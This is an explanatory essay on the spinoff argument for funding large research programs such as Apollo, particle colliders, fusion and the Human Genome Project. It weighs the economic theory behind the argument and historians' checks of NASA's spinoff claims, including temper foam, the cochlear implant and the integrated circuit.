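# The spinoff justification for big science programs and its critics

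## What the spinoff argument claims and the programs that used it

The spinoff justification is an argument for spending public money on very large research programs. Its supporters count the useful things a program produces on the way to its goal, such as new materials, medical devices or software, as part of the return. Politicians, agencies and scientists have made this argument for the Apollo Moon landings, particle accelerators, fusion reactors and the Human Genome Project. Researchers who want to take neural networks apart and explain them completely, a project that may last decades, could make it for their own work.

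A recent example from NASA is the Cordella sensor, an implant that measures pressure in the artery between the heart and the lungs to give early warning of heart failure. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in June 2024. *Spinoff 2026* (2026), the fiftieth edition of NASA's yearly catalogue of commercial technology, traces the device to two engineers at the agency's Glenn Research Center in Cleveland. Almost 25 years before the approval, Rainee Simons and Félix Miranda noticed that the wired monitors astronauts wore while exercising were clumsy. In 2003 they patented a spiral about a millimetre square that draws power from an outside radio signal and sends back a reading. A heart surgeon read one of their papers, and in 2007 he and an engineer founded a company, Endotronix, to turn the invention into a product. The company obtained more than 30 patents of its own and began clinical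 trials in 2017. In one trial, hospital admissions for heart failure were down 73 percent a year after implantation.

How far a sensor like this justifies the cost of a space program depends on how much of the device came from NASA, whether someone else would have built it anyway, and what the same money would have bought elsewhere. Economists and historians have separate terms for these questions, but people arguing about spinoffs often confuse them.

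### The terms

A *spinoff* is a useful product or technique that a program produces incidentally. Strictly, the word covers only things that would not exist without the program. Most people use it more loosely, and NASA uses it very loosely, for any commercial product or service that incorporates the agency's technology or expertise and benefits the public. This includes hardware NASA designed, products whose makers used NASA data, products NASA staff helped test, and businesses that former employees built on skills they learned at the agency.

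The alloy nitinol, which returns to its original shape when heated, shows how the two senses differ. The Naval Ordnance Laboratory discovered its properties in 1959. NASA sponsored extensive tests in the late 1960s and published a paper about the alloy in 1972, and a Pennsylvania firm, Metalwerks, started from the published data when it developed its own nitinol. The firm's products are spinoffs by NASA's loose definition, but they meet the strict one only if they would not exist without the agency's work. The loose definition does require that a product be for sale. NASA's *Spinoff Frequently Asked Questions* cites a NASA technique for restoring fire-damaged artwork, which the agency classes as a "success" rather than a spinoff because nobody sells it.

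*Mission value* is the worth of the program's stated goal. For Apollo, that is what landing people on the Moon and bringing them home was worth to the United States, in knowledge, prestige or anything else.

A *spillover* is a benefit of research that reaches people or firms who did not pay for it. If a NASA contractor finds a better way to weld a fuel tank and a nearby factory copies it, the factory's savings are a spillover. Spinoffs often spill over, but so can a program's main result. The Human Genome Project's goal was to sequence the human genome, and any drug company may read the published sequence for free.

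The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the program, including inventions that would still have been made, at the same time or later. Webre (1988), in *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, describes a case from Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory in Illinois. Fermilab needed 990 superconducting magnets for an accelerator, found no commercial supplier, and developed the manufacturing process with contractors. Manufacturers then found other uses for the technology, mainly in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners. Webre thought superconductors might have found commercial uses anyway, and credited Fermilab with speeding up the process and bearing the first costs. On that reading, the benefit of the program is the value of having the technology years earlier, which is much less than the full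 value of the scanners.

*Additionality* is the share of a measured benefit that is new to the economy rather than moved from someone else. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2023) used patent records to follow inventors and found that those working in space industries moved towards places with the skills the space program needed. When such an inventor files a patent in the new county, it raises that county's total but may not raise the national total.

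*Opportunity cost* is what the same money and people would have produced in their best alternative use. Webre estimated that building the Super Collider would have taken about $600 million a year for five years, equal to 13 percent of federal spending on basic research in the physical sciences. If that money came out of the existing research budget, the opportunity cost would be the best physics, chemistry and astronomy it could otherwise have supported.

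Finally, the *multiplier* is the total economic activity that follows from one unit of spending, whatever the spending is for. Kantor and Whalley estimate a local multiplier of about 1.6 for NASA's payments to contractors during the space race, meaning that each dollar of contracts led to about $1.60 of manufacturing value added (roughly, the value of factories' output minus the cost of their materials). Highway spending also has a multiplier, even if it produces no new inventions.

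### The four programs

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy proposed that the United States land a man on the Moon and return him safely before the decade was out. The resulting program, Apollo, made six landings. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts its cost at 25.8 billion dollars between 1960 and 1973, or about 309 billion in 2025 dollars. At the peak in 1966 NASA received 4.4 percent of the federal budget. Most of the work went to private firms. In 1965 contractors employed 376,700 people on NASA projects, while the agency itself employed 34,300. Supporters promised an economic return from early on. The American Scholar's *The NASA You Never Hear About* quotes Olin Teague, a Texas congressman, predicting in 1963 that space spending would bring "a new industrial revolution". A 1976 economic study estimated the return at seven dollars for every dollar spent.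 NASA still makes the broad claim. When the 2026 catalogue came out, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the agency's work had "always delivered returns well beyond the mission itself", according to Space Coast Daily's *SPINOFF 2026* (2026).

Particle physicists smash particles together at very high energies to find out what matter is made of. The Superconducting Super Collider was to be the largest machine for this, a 53-mile ring in which two proton beams, each at 20 trillion electron volts, would collide head on. Physicists hoped it would reveal particles that existed only in theory. In 1988 the Department of Energy estimated that it would cost $4.4 billion in 1988 dollars and hoped to get $1.8 billion of that from outside the federal government, mainly from the host state and other countries. The estimate was $5.9 billion when construction began in 1989 and nearly $11 billion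 by 1993, according to the American Physical Society. Congress cancelled the project that October. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) reports that by then it had cost more than $2 billion, including a contribution from Texas, where it was being built.

In the House of Representatives, the collider's supporters made broad claims for its practical uses, "particularly in medicine", according to The Scientist's *SSC Debate*. They also hoped it would benefit industry. The machine needed about 10,000 superconducting magnets when American firms made between 400 and 600 a year. Webre records the question of whether such a large order might create a new industry, as the Minuteman II missile and Apollo had done for integrated circuits.

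Europe's counterpart is CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, which opened near Geneva in the 1950s and is funded by its member states. CERN planned a collider about a third as powerful as the American one and saved money by putting it in a tunnel it was already building for another machine. This became the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012. CERN began documenting its side benefits early, with a 1984 report on the economic and commercial spinoffs of its physics program.

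Fusion research has the longest wait of the four. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. Since the 1950s, governments have paid scientists to turn it into a source of power. Soviet scientists started up the first tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber that holds hot gas in place with magnetic fields, in 1958. The largest one yet, ITER, is under construction in the south of France. According to ITER's *FAQs*, its purpose is to prove that fusion is a viable energy source. It is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, but it will not generate electricity. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States share the cost. Europe pays 45.6 percent of construction and the others pay 9.1 percent each. The members deliver nine-tenths of this as finished components, systems and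 buildings.

ITER's schedule and projected cost have changed considerably. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) gives the first projection as 10 billion dollars, with experiments starting in 2020. Revisions in 2016 and 2024 each added 5.2 billion dollars, and full operation is now due in 2039. The resulting total of about 20 billion dollars looks low beside the European Court of Auditors' October 2025 figure of 25.8 billion euros for Europe's contribution alone, reported by Feore (2026) in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global*. A single price for the machine is hard to state because so much of the payment arrives as hardware. By July 2026, workers had installed six of the nine sections of the reactor's core, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

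In the United States, Congress asked for an account of fusion's spinoffs. Van Dam (2015), presenting the request to the government's fusion advisory committee, quoted lawmakers' instruction to report on what the field had contributed to science and to "new technologies beyond possible applications in fusion energy". The committee responded that September with *Applications of Fusion Energy Sciences Research* (Wendt, Callis and colleagues, 2015).

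The Human Genome Project was an international effort to map the roughly three billion DNA bases in a human cell, and its leaders declared it complete in 2003. The US federal government spent 3.8 billion dollars on it between 1988 and 2003, or 5.6 billion in 2010 dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Economic Benefits* page. That sum excludes spending by funders in other countries. *Economic Impact of the Human Genome Project* (2011), a report by the American research organisation Battelle, put the return at 141 dollars for every federal dollar, which is the best-known figure in this field. President Obama rounded it to 140 dollars in his 2013 State of the Union address, excerpted in Physics Today's *Science in the state of the union address* (2013), and used it again in January 2015, as *Obama Juices the Genome Numbers* (2015) records. The project's stated goal was to produce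 a tool for other researchers, so a drug or test that relies on the sequence could count as mission value or as a spinoff, depending on how broadly one reads that goal.

### How NASA made the claim routine

NASA built a formal program around the spinoff argument. Its legal basis was the Space Act of 1958, the law that created the agency. According to NASA's summary, Section 203 called for the agency to share its research and development with the public. NASA set up the Technology Utilization Program to do this in 1962 (The American Scholar dates the effort to 1964). The program had an office at each of NASA's field centers and four Industrial Applications Centers, which had grown to ten by the early 1980s. Scientists and engineers could find out which NASA technologies were available from a publication called *Tech Briefs*.

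According to NASA's history of the publication, once commercial products began to appear, the agency considered presenting an annual report on them at congressional budget hearings. It issued black-and-white reports in 1973 and 1974. These proved popular, and in 1976 NASA turned them into *Spinoff*, a colour publication that has appeared every year since.

The American Scholar describes a more active role for Congress. Apollo was over, NASA's budget had fallen steeply, and members of the House Committee on Science and Technology were annoyed that the agency's leaders did so little to advertise the everyday uses of their work. Bob Casey, another Texas congressman, recalled warning NASA's leaders that they had better work on problems such as waste treatment. The first issue of *Spinoff* had 56 items, including a sewage plant. Teague kept track of the press coverage and put favourable articles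 into the Congressional Record.

NASA has been open that the publication is meant to justify its funding. The agency's history calls it "a convincing justification for the continued expenditure of NASA funds", and Jim Bridenstine, a later administrator, told The American Scholar that "we put that together really for the Hill", meaning Congress. The publication had featured more than 2,400 technologies by its 2026 edition.

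### A possible new user of the argument

Ambitious interpretability is the long-term program of explaining how a neural network computes its outputs, fully enough to reverse-engineer it. Engineers train a network by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs are good, which produces a working system but no account of how it works. A complete account would let people check what an AI system is doing, and why, before they rely on it. Producing one may take decades, because the networks are enormous, a single unit often plays a part in many unrelated computations, researchers have no agreed test for when an explanation is complete, and each new generation of models is larger. Because the work is slow and companies already sell these systems to the public, funders, and researchers working on more immediate safety problems, ask what the program can produce before it is finished. Its supporters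 can point to by-products, such as tools that detect or change a model's behaviour.

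## When by-products are a reason to fund a program

People who defend a program by its by-products usually borrow an argument from economics that governments should fund research because private firms will not pay for enough of it. Two economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, developed this argument around the start of the space race. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Richard Nelson remarked that since Sputnik it had become "almost trite" to complain that the country spent too little on basic science (quoted in Kantor and Whalley). Arrow (1962) set out the fuller theory in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*.

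Arrow began with the risk that research will fail. A firm cannot buy insurance against failure, because it would then have less reason to succeed. A large company can spread the risk over many small projects, but he thought this was only a partial solution.

Knowledge is also hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what a discovery is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Patents help up to a point. Arrow imagined tests showing that a metal resists high heat. The discoverer might be able to charge firms that use the metal for its heat resistance. But an inventor who is led by the discovery to test chemically related metals has also gained from it, and a patent law that made every such inventor pay would be impossibly complicated.

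Another problem is that inventors earn nothing from discoveries they give away. Yet society gains most if everyone can use a discovery for free once it exists, because it costs the same to make however many factories use it. These problems are worst for basic research, because its results are useful mainly to other researchers. Nelson had therefore argued that basic research usually belonged in universities and public laboratories rather than company laboratories, since they were more likely to publish what they found.

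All this supports public spending on research in general, but it gives no reason to prefer a Moon landing to a cancer laboratory, since firms underinvest in both. Arrow suggested starting with a wide variety of studies, because nobody can rank them well at the beginning, and dropping the less promising ones as results come in. That advice fits poorly with funding a single very large project. Webre similarly wrote, about the Super Collider, that Congress might expect science as a whole to repay the nation, but that the chance of any individual project doing so was "quite small".

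Critics of spinoffs sometimes get the economics wrong too. Pike (1995), in *NASA Technological Spinoff Fables*, rightly pointed out that nobody had grounds for assuming that NASA's research earned the same return as commercial research. He added that one could just as easily assume a return of about zero, since otherwise private firms would do the work. But if Arrow is right that firms leave plenty of worthwhile research undone, their absence from a field is weak evidence that research there is worthless.

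### The decision rule

In Arrow's theory, a government should spend on research until the next dollar would do as much good somewhere else. For a single program, this becomes a test. Fund it if

*expected mission value + expected spinoff value − cost > net value of the best alternative use*

where every term is discounted, meaning that later benefits count for less. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a benefit of $1 billion in twenty years' time is worth about $377 million today.

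Spinoff value is the term people most often inflate. Suppose a program will yield a device in ten years, that the device will be worth $1 billion a year to its users, and that without the program someone else would have invented it five years later. The program's spinoff value today is $12.9 billion if it gets credit for every future year of use, but $2.8 billion if it gets credit only for the five years by which the device came early. The costs of turning an idea into a product must also be subtracted. Webre noted that development takes roughly two-thirds of all research and development spending, and that modern electronics depended on quantum mechanics but could not have come from it alone.

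The table applies the rule to three imaginary programs, in billions of dollars at today's value. Each program costs 10, and the best other use of that money would return 12, a net gain of 2.

| | Mission is enough | Spinoffs tip the decision | Mission falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission value | 15 | 11.5 | 4 |
| Spinoff value | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Cost | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Net value without spinoffs | 5 | 1.5 | −6 |
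| Net value with spinoffs | 6 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Net value of best alternative | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When a program's mission is enough to justify funding it, spinoffs are a bonus and the case doesn't depend on them. Many scientists would put their own field in this category. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, who ran CERN in the 1990s, listed four classes of benefit in *What's the Use of Basic Science?* (1998) and put contributions to culture first. He also quoted the German physicist Lichtenberg, who thought in 1782 that an instant cure for toothache might be worth more than a new planet, but still opened that year's diary with the planet. Nobody knows how to put a price on discovering a planet, so two reasonable people can disagree about whether the same program's mission is enough to justify funding it.

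In the close decision, a modest spinoff value is enough to change which option is better, and so is a modest error in estimating that value. If half of those spinoffs would have appeared without the program, its net value drops to 2, the same as the alternative's.

The program with the weak mission yields a net gain of $3 billion, against $2 billion from the ordinary return on the same money, but it would be the worse choice if the government could get the same inventions by paying researchers $3 billion to work on them directly. Direct funding would yield a net gain of $6 billion, and the remaining $7 billion would add $1.4 billion if it earned the ordinary return, for a total of $7.4 billion. Larger spinoffs would not help the program, because both routes deliver them. The program can be the better choice only if its mission is worth the extra money it costs, and here the extra cost is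 $7 billion for a mission worth $4 billion.

The result depends heavily on how much direct funding would produce. If $3 billion of directed research produced only half of the inventions, by value, its net gain would be $1.5 billion, or $2.9 billion with the return on the unspent money. The program's net gain would then be slightly larger than that of directed research.

### The case for paying directly

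Some physicists think direct funding would do much better than that. Orzel (2010), in *Bell Labs vs. the LHC*, guessed that the inventions of Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research arm, had repaid their cost better than CERN had, even if CERN got generous credit for the World Wide Web, which began there. He knew of no one who had done the calculation. He reasoned that Bell Labs worked on devices that factories could make in large numbers and that ran off ordinary power lines, whereas the Large Hadron Collider is necessarily one of a kind. Bell Labs is a slightly awkward model for a government, though, because its parent company dominated the American telephone business and could keep more of the value of its research than most firms can.

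Pike cited a 1989 study for NASA by the Chapman Research Group, which looked at technologies featured in the agency's *Spinoff* catalogue from 1978 to 1986. It found about $5 billion in sales and savings from products or companies that would not have existed without NASA. The agency's budgets over those years came to more than $54 billion. Aeronautics research, which aimed to improve commercial aircraft, cost about $2.5 billion and contributed to more than $10 billion in aircraft sales. Pike put the return at ten cents on the dollar for spinoffs and four to one for aeronautics research.

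Neither figure is a true return, since sales are not net benefits. NASA may also have contributed little to the aircraft sales, and some of the catalogue's products probably came from earlier spending. Still, the gap is wide, and its direction is what one would expect if research is more likely to improve a commercial product when it aims to.

However, funding research aimed at a product does not guarantee getting one. Webre found that much of the research that the Department of Energy and the federal Synthetic Fuels Corporation sponsored on behalf of private users had little success. Health and agriculture were exceptions. Anyone who proposes direct funding therefore has to show that it would work in the field concerned, and the $3 billion price in the example may be far too low.

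The economic historian Robert Fogel raised a different doubt. He was known for asking how much worse off nineteenth-century America would have been without railways, given that it could have moved goods by canal and wagon. Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?* draws the lesson that people can easily overstate the benefits of new things. In *Railroads as an analogy to the space effort*, Fogel (1966) turned to Apollo, and Kantor and Whalley count him among the economists who doubted that research for a mission would produce commercially relevant technology. His doubt was a forecast, made three years before the first landing. His method of comparing each spinoff with what people would have used instead, often something nearly as good, has lasted better than the forecast.

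Another objection is that industry may not lack new technology. Pike argued that engineers can build many more things than customers will buy, citing quadraphonic sound, Betamax cassettes and laser video-discs, which all worked but failed commercially. Nelson (1959) had already concluded from a survey of the literature, in *The Economics of Invention*, that the prospect of profit strongly motivates invention. If so, a program that produces more new devices may change little, because inventors would have produced similar ones once enough people wanted them.

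### Weinberg's criteria

Even a government that accepts all of this has to divide its science budget. Alvin Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a centre of nuclear research in Tennessee. In his essay *Criteria for scientific choice* (1964, first published in 1963), he argued that society would eventually limit what it gave to science and would have to choose between fields as different as high-energy physics and oceanography.

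Weinberg separated internal criteria from external ones. Internal criteria concern how well scientists do the work, which depends on whether the field is ripe for progress and whether its people are good. External criteria concern why anyone should pay for the work, and he gave them more weight. They include technological merit, the value of the knowledge for some practical goal, and social merit, its relevance to human welfare and values. The most original is scientific merit, which he measured by how much a field helps the sciences around it. Specialists are poor judges of their own field's scientific merit because they see it from the inside.

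Weinberg then graded five fields. He gave molecular biology the highest marks because it was progressing quickly and mattered to medicine and much of the rest of biology. High-energy physics had excellent people and endless interesting problems, but he thought it had little bearing on other sciences and essentially none on technology or welfare. He would have minded less if it had been cheap, and his main concern was the gifted people it took from other fields. He graded human spaceflight poorly for similar reasons. He wrote that if the aim was prestige, one should ask whether a man on the Moon would bring more of it than solving the waterlogging of farmland in Pakistan's Indus valley.

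Incidental inventions have almost no place in this scheme. Weinberg accepted that they happened but thought they were exceptions. But his criteria are only as good as the forecasts behind them, and his own forecasts were mixed. He was right about molecular biology. He also rated nuclear energy, his own laboratory's field, highly and expected that within ten or fifteen years it could develop reactors that could use a practically unlimited supply of uranium and thorium. More than sixty years later, such reactors supply very little of the world's electricity.

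### What defenders reply

One common reply is that big projects train people. According to CERN's *Can ‘useless’ knowledge be useful?*, about a thousand people a year earn higher degrees for work done there, and many take their skills into industry. This is a real benefit, but nearly all good research trains people, so it counts in a program's favour only if the program trains more people, or trains them better, than the same money would elsewhere. Webre's figures for American high-energy physics are discouraging. In 1988 the field received 6.6 percent of federal money for basic science but had only 0.6 percent of the country's doctoral students in science. Webre warned against simply counting heads, because that would reward outdated, labour-intensive methods. In the early 1970s people searched photographs of particle tracks by eye, and by the late 1980s computers did most of this. Still,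 better training would have to make up for a tenfold gap between the field's share of the money and its share of the students.

Another reply is that direct funding may be cheaper, but if legislators would never vote for it, the money saved by cancelling a big program will not go to better research. The Kennedy administration did try for both a big program and direct support for civilian research. Time's *Industry Aiming at the Market Instead of the Moon* describes the Commerce Department pressing Congress for a civilian technology program, with tax relief for private research and closer links between companies and universities. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, said, "If we had the will to do both, we would do both," so he evidently thought that money was not the obstacle.

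Congress has not always been so unwilling. *The Economic Value of Space Exploration*, published in Resources, records that it added solar heating and electric vehicles to NASA's legal goals in the 1970s, although this could equally suggest that practical research passes more easily when a space agency does it. The budget figures in Webre's study show more clearly that legislators moved money towards a field that promised more practical results. Between 1970 and 1988 the life sciences' share of federal basic research rose from 36 to about 47 percent, and half of that gain came from high-energy physics' share.

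A scientist lobbying for a telescope can reasonably make the political reply, taking the habits of Congress as given, but a member of Congress cannot, because they would be citing their own reluctance as a reason. Even if the money did leave research altogether, it would still pay for something else. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, made this point in a 1977 review, which Pike quotes, that named defence procurement, energy research and tax cuts as other ways to get similar economic effects.

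Defenders have a stronger case when they argue that extreme requirements force advances. A program that needs a magnet or computer that nobody sells has to create it, and Webre agreed that this raises the chance of a spinoff. He also found that federal agencies had done best when they needed a technology for their own use and bought a large share of the early output, as they did with the first computers and integrated circuits. This partly answers Pike's point about markets, because a big program can be the first customer for a new product.

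The spinoff argument works only if other customers later want roughly the same thing. The Super Collider's magnet order would have ended after about five years, and Webre calculated that the practice would make magnets only 10 to 15 percent cheaper, too little to create many new uses. A German study of patents from 1990, also quoted by Pike, found very few spinoffs from highly specialised space projects, whose requirements can be so extreme that nobody else shares them.

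The strongest reply to the case for direct funding is that nobody can order an invention that nobody has imagined. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), the economist Nelson thought that his own earlier paper and Arrow's had both underrated this problem. They had written as if researchers faced known odds, like gamblers. In many cases, the people involved had not thought of the path that their work eventually took, so they could not have given it a probability. A government that paid only for inventions it could describe in advance would miss the inventions that came from such work.

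Surprises also happen in directed research. Nelson's example is the transistor. William Shockley's team at Bell Labs was trying to build an amplifier, and the device worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley went back to the theory, and the work eventually won him a Nobel Prize. Some fields are also more likely than others to produce something useful. Nelson cites two surveys in which managers of industrial research named the academic fields that had helped them most. They mostly chose fields that aim to solve practical problems, among which he includes engineering, materials science and computer science. Such surveys probably undercount slow influences like that of quantum mechanics on electronics, which took decades. Even so, they suggest that a government that cannot choose the invention can still improve its odds by choosing the field.

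Unpredictability also limits what a program's supporters can promise. If nobody can foresee the useful results of research, supporters cannot know that a particular program will produce a particular cure or industry, or that its surprises will be worth more than those of other research. Supporters of Apollo were less careful. The New Republic's *A Case for Cutting NASA's Budget* quotes the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun forecasting in January 1967 that knowledge from space research could soon bring gains of up to $83 billion a year, nearly a tenth of American economic output at the time. That December President Johnson said that the value of the $20 billion already spent might be "millions of times greater" than the investment, though even one million times would have exceeded twenty thousand years of that output.

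Supporters of a program could defend a more modest claim by estimating its spinoffs from those of similar programs, provided that they also counted the failures. An insurer does much the same when it sets a price from past fires without knowing which houses will burn down. Webre noted that for at least ten years the government had paid for devices meant to do the job of the integrated circuit, and that most of the money had probably gone to projects that failed. Arrow, too, thought that past rates of return were probably the best guide a government could hope for, though he called the difficulties of calculating them "formidable".

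## NASA's lists of inventions and the historians who checked them

NASA's catalogue is the best-known record of past spinoffs, but the way the agency selects and describes entries limits its use for estimating a program's spinoffs. The catalogue includes only products that are for sale, so it leaves out inventions that found no buyers and the money spent on them. Each entry follows a technology outward from NASA, which makes it easy to overlook people elsewhere who were working on the same thing. Because the entries are success stories, their writers also have little reason to work out when the product would have arrived without NASA.

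NASA's history division commissioned some of the missing research on the agency's spinoff claims. *Historical Studies in the Societal Impact of Spaceflight* (Dick, 2015) includes a chapter on medical technology by the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge and one on integrated circuits by the historian Andrew Butrica. Both scholars compared NASA's claims with patents, company histories and technical reports.

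### Tang, Teflon and Velcro

The public often gives NASA more credit than the agency claims. In a 1980 poll of adults in Kentucky, which Bainbridge reanalysed, 48 percent thought that Teflon came from the space program and 37 percent thought it did not. NASA says that Teflon, Tang and Velcro are not its spinoffs. General Foods developed Tang, a powdered orange drink, in 1957, the year before Congress created NASA. It became famous when John Glenn drank it in orbit in 1962. Chemists at DuPont discovered Teflon by accident in 1938 while studying refrigerants, according to Invention & Technology's *Nasa Spinoffs* (2008). A Swiss engineer, George de Mestral, invented Velcro in 1941 after looking at burrs that stuck to his clothes on a hike. NASA bought all three products, and its astronauts gave them publicity.

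Other cases are harder to sort into true and false. Black & Decker unveiled the first cordless power tool in 1961 and later designed a battery-powered drill for collecting samples on the Moon. In 1979 it began selling the Dustbuster, a cordless vacuum cleaner, which NASA counts as a spinoff. Invention & Technology labels it "fact", because the company used knowledge and a computer program from the drill project. But the company was already making cordless tools and might well have thought of a cordless vacuum cleaner by itself, so the drill project may only have improved the product or brought it forward.

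Temper foam, the slow-springing material found in many mattresses, has a better claim to being a NASA invention. In the 1960s an engineer named Charles Yost studied aeroplane crash survival for NASA. In a 1968 report, he and Ronald Oates criticised sponge and rubber for bouncing back after an impact, and concluded that a good cushion should fit people of different sizes and absorb a shock without rebounding at once. Yost and Charles Kubokawa of NASA's Ames Research Center are generally credited with inventing a foam that does this. The date is uncertain, as Invention & Technology gives 1968 and NASA gives the 1970s.

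Bainbridge accepts temper foam as a genuine NASA spinoff, but he points out that a Swedish company spent nearly a decade and millions of dollars making it comfortable to sleep on. He also credits the foam to NASA's aeronautics research rather than its space program, so it is a good argument for research into safer aircraft seats but does little to justify going to the Moon.

### Medical inventions

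Bainbridge examined eleven medical cases, few of them as clear as the foam. One of the eleven was the cochlear implant, which lets some deaf people hear by stimulating the auditory nerve. NASA's 2003 catalogue attributes it to Adam Kissiah, an engineer at Kennedy Space Center who had hearing problems. Kissiah studied the subject in the centre's library during lunch breaks and evenings for three years, and obtained a patent in 1977.

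However, researchers in France had carried out clinical experiments in 1957, and Robin Michelson had patented an implant in 1973. Michelson's device sent the nerve a single signal. Kissiah's design sent different signals to different parts of the nerve, which is much closer to how the ear works. The company that tried to develop his design failed. In 1978 Graeme Clark, an Australian who had started work on the problem in 1967, gave a patient a working implant with ten channels. Kissiah's patent still had some influence, since 45 later American patents cite it, including one of Clark's. But so many people were working on the problem that deaf patients would probably not have waited much longer without him.

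Some of the catalogue's products worked but were never widely used. Starting in 1977, NASA and Stanford University developed a machine that measures the stiffness of an arm or leg bone by vibrating it. NASA wanted it because astronauts lose bone in orbit, and the 1996 catalogue presented it as a promising tool for treating osteoporosis. NASA used other methods when it studied astronauts' bone loss in 2001.

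NASA's part in a technology it helped can be small, as with nitinol, a shape-memory alloy discovered by the Navy. Bainbridge found 6,154 American patents that mentioned the alloy, and 114 of them also mentioned NASA. Of those 114, only 12 came directly from work done for the agency. Most of the others cited NASA publications, including 66 that cited its 1972 report. One inventor who benefited was George Andreasen, an Iowa dentist who patented nitinol wire for straightening teeth. He got his first sample from the Navy, but his patent refers readers to a NASA study for the alloy's properties.

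Bainbridge concluded that an invention rarely arises entirely within the space program and then finds a use outside it. More often, NASA improved something that already existed or supported one of several competing versions. He suggested treating "spinoff" as a mass noun, like "water", because it is a general flow of technical progress that can't be counted. This probably describes how technology develops more accurately than a list of inventions does, but it is much harder to test. A historian can check who invented a foam but has no similar way to measure a flow of progress.

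### The integrated circuit

The integrated circuit, or chip, is the most important invention that people credit to Apollo. It combines transistors, which act as tiny electronic switches, with other components on a single piece of material, usually silicon. Nearly all modern electronics depend on it.

The integrated circuit was invented independently of Apollo. A British engineer, Geoffrey Dummer, described the idea in 1952 but failed to get enough money from his government to develop it. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments built a working circuit by 12 September 1958, a few weeks before NASA opened. His circuit relied on gold wires attached by hand, which made it hard to build anything complicated. In July 1959, Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor filed for a patent on a design that replaced the wires with fine lines of metal laid over an insulating layer. Fairchild introduced its first commercial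 chip in March 1961, two months before Kennedy proposed the Moon landing.

The US government had been paying for other ways to shrink electronics. The Navy spent almost $5 million on Project Tinkertoy, a system for automatically assembling circuits from stacks of ceramic wafers, but designed it around vacuum tubes just as transistors were about to replace them. The Army's Micromodule program received $26 million between 1958 and 1963, before chips made it obsolete. A fair estimate has to include both of these failures.

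Apollo's supporters have a better case when they say it created a market for the chip. The spacecraft needed a small, light guidance computer, and Eldon Hall, one of the computer's designers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, decided to build it from chips. In early 1962 he ordered 100 from Fairchild to test, at $43.50 each. Laws (2019), in *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*, reports that by 1963 the project was using 60 percent of American chip production. Fairchild struggled to keep up until it adopted a new way of growing silicon layers, which increased its yield of working chips more than 25-fold. NASA's contractors used nearly 200,000 chips for the first version of the computer and 800,000 for the second.

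Butrica could not establish how many chips NASA bought. Hall later put the number at more than a million between 1962 and 1967, but *Aviation Week* reported in November 1964 that all of Apollo had bought 200,000. Both figures could be right if most of the purchases came after that report, as Laws's numbers imply. The 60 percent share is harder to believe, because Butrica puts total shipments in 1963 at 4.5 million chips. Even if all 200,000 of Apollo's early chips had arrived that year, they would have been less than 5 percent of the total. Either the two sources counted different things or one of them is badly wrong.

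The Air Force was another large customer for chips. Its Minuteman II nuclear missile used about 3,000 in its guidance and control system, and by 1965 manufacturers were producing six or seven missiles a week. Six missiles a week would need 18,000 chips, or more than 900,000 a year. Butrica cites a study's estimate of more than 4,000 a week, or about 200,000 a year, which seems too low. Apollo bought its million or so chips over at least five years, so Minuteman was probably the larger customer once production was under way. Butrica considers their exact shares unknowable because the government's statistics put NASA and the armed forces in a single "defense" category.

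Apollo did choose chips before Minuteman did, however, and its early orders went mostly to Fairchild, the company that did the most to open up the commercial market. Texas Instruments, Westinghouse and RCA supplied Minuteman.

In 1961 Texas Instruments cut the price of its chip from $435 to $76 in 90 days, with little effect on sales. A chip could still cost up to 50 times as much as the separate parts it replaced. In the spring of 1964, Fairchild began selling some chips at a loss, for less than the price of the separate parts. It had used the same tactic successfully with transistors. Within a year it received a single order for 500,000 chips, and in 1966 the computer company Burroughs ordered 20 million. The historians Leslie Berlin and Christophe Lécuyer see Fairchild's price cut as the breakthrough, and Butrica thinks their explanation rules out any effect from NASA's purchases.

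That conclusion seems too strong. A company that sells below cost is usually betting that its costs will fall, and Fairchild had just raised its yields enormously while trying to fill Apollo's orders. Herbert Kleiman, who wrote a dissertation on the chip industry in 1966, thought Fairchild was unlikely to have launched its commercial line without NASA's support. He also thought NASA's decision must have reassured engineers who were unsure about chips, though he called this effect impossible to measure. But Fairchild was already making money from transistors and could perhaps have paid for the price cut itself.

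Any effect Apollo had must have come mostly from its first 200,000 chips. Laws reports that by the time the second version of the computer entered production, the leading manufacturers were so busy with other customers that they had little interest in NASA's demanding orders. Philco, which was trying to get back into the business, made most of the remaining 800,000. Apollo probably helped the commercial chip arrive somewhat sooner, but it would have arrived anyway.

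Butrica also looked at NASA's own research on making chips, which popular accounts mostly ignore. A faulty part could ruin a mission, so the agency's laboratories and contractors studied why chips fail, patented methods for cutting up silicon wafers and finding leaks in packaging, and helped turn the scanning electron microscope into a tool for inspecting chips. NASA also bought new technology early. The first chips in space flew in November 1963 on a scientific satellite, the Interplanetary Monitoring Platform. For a later satellite in the series, NASA gave a small California company its first contract for chips made with metal-oxide-semiconductor transistors, the type that now dominates the industry.

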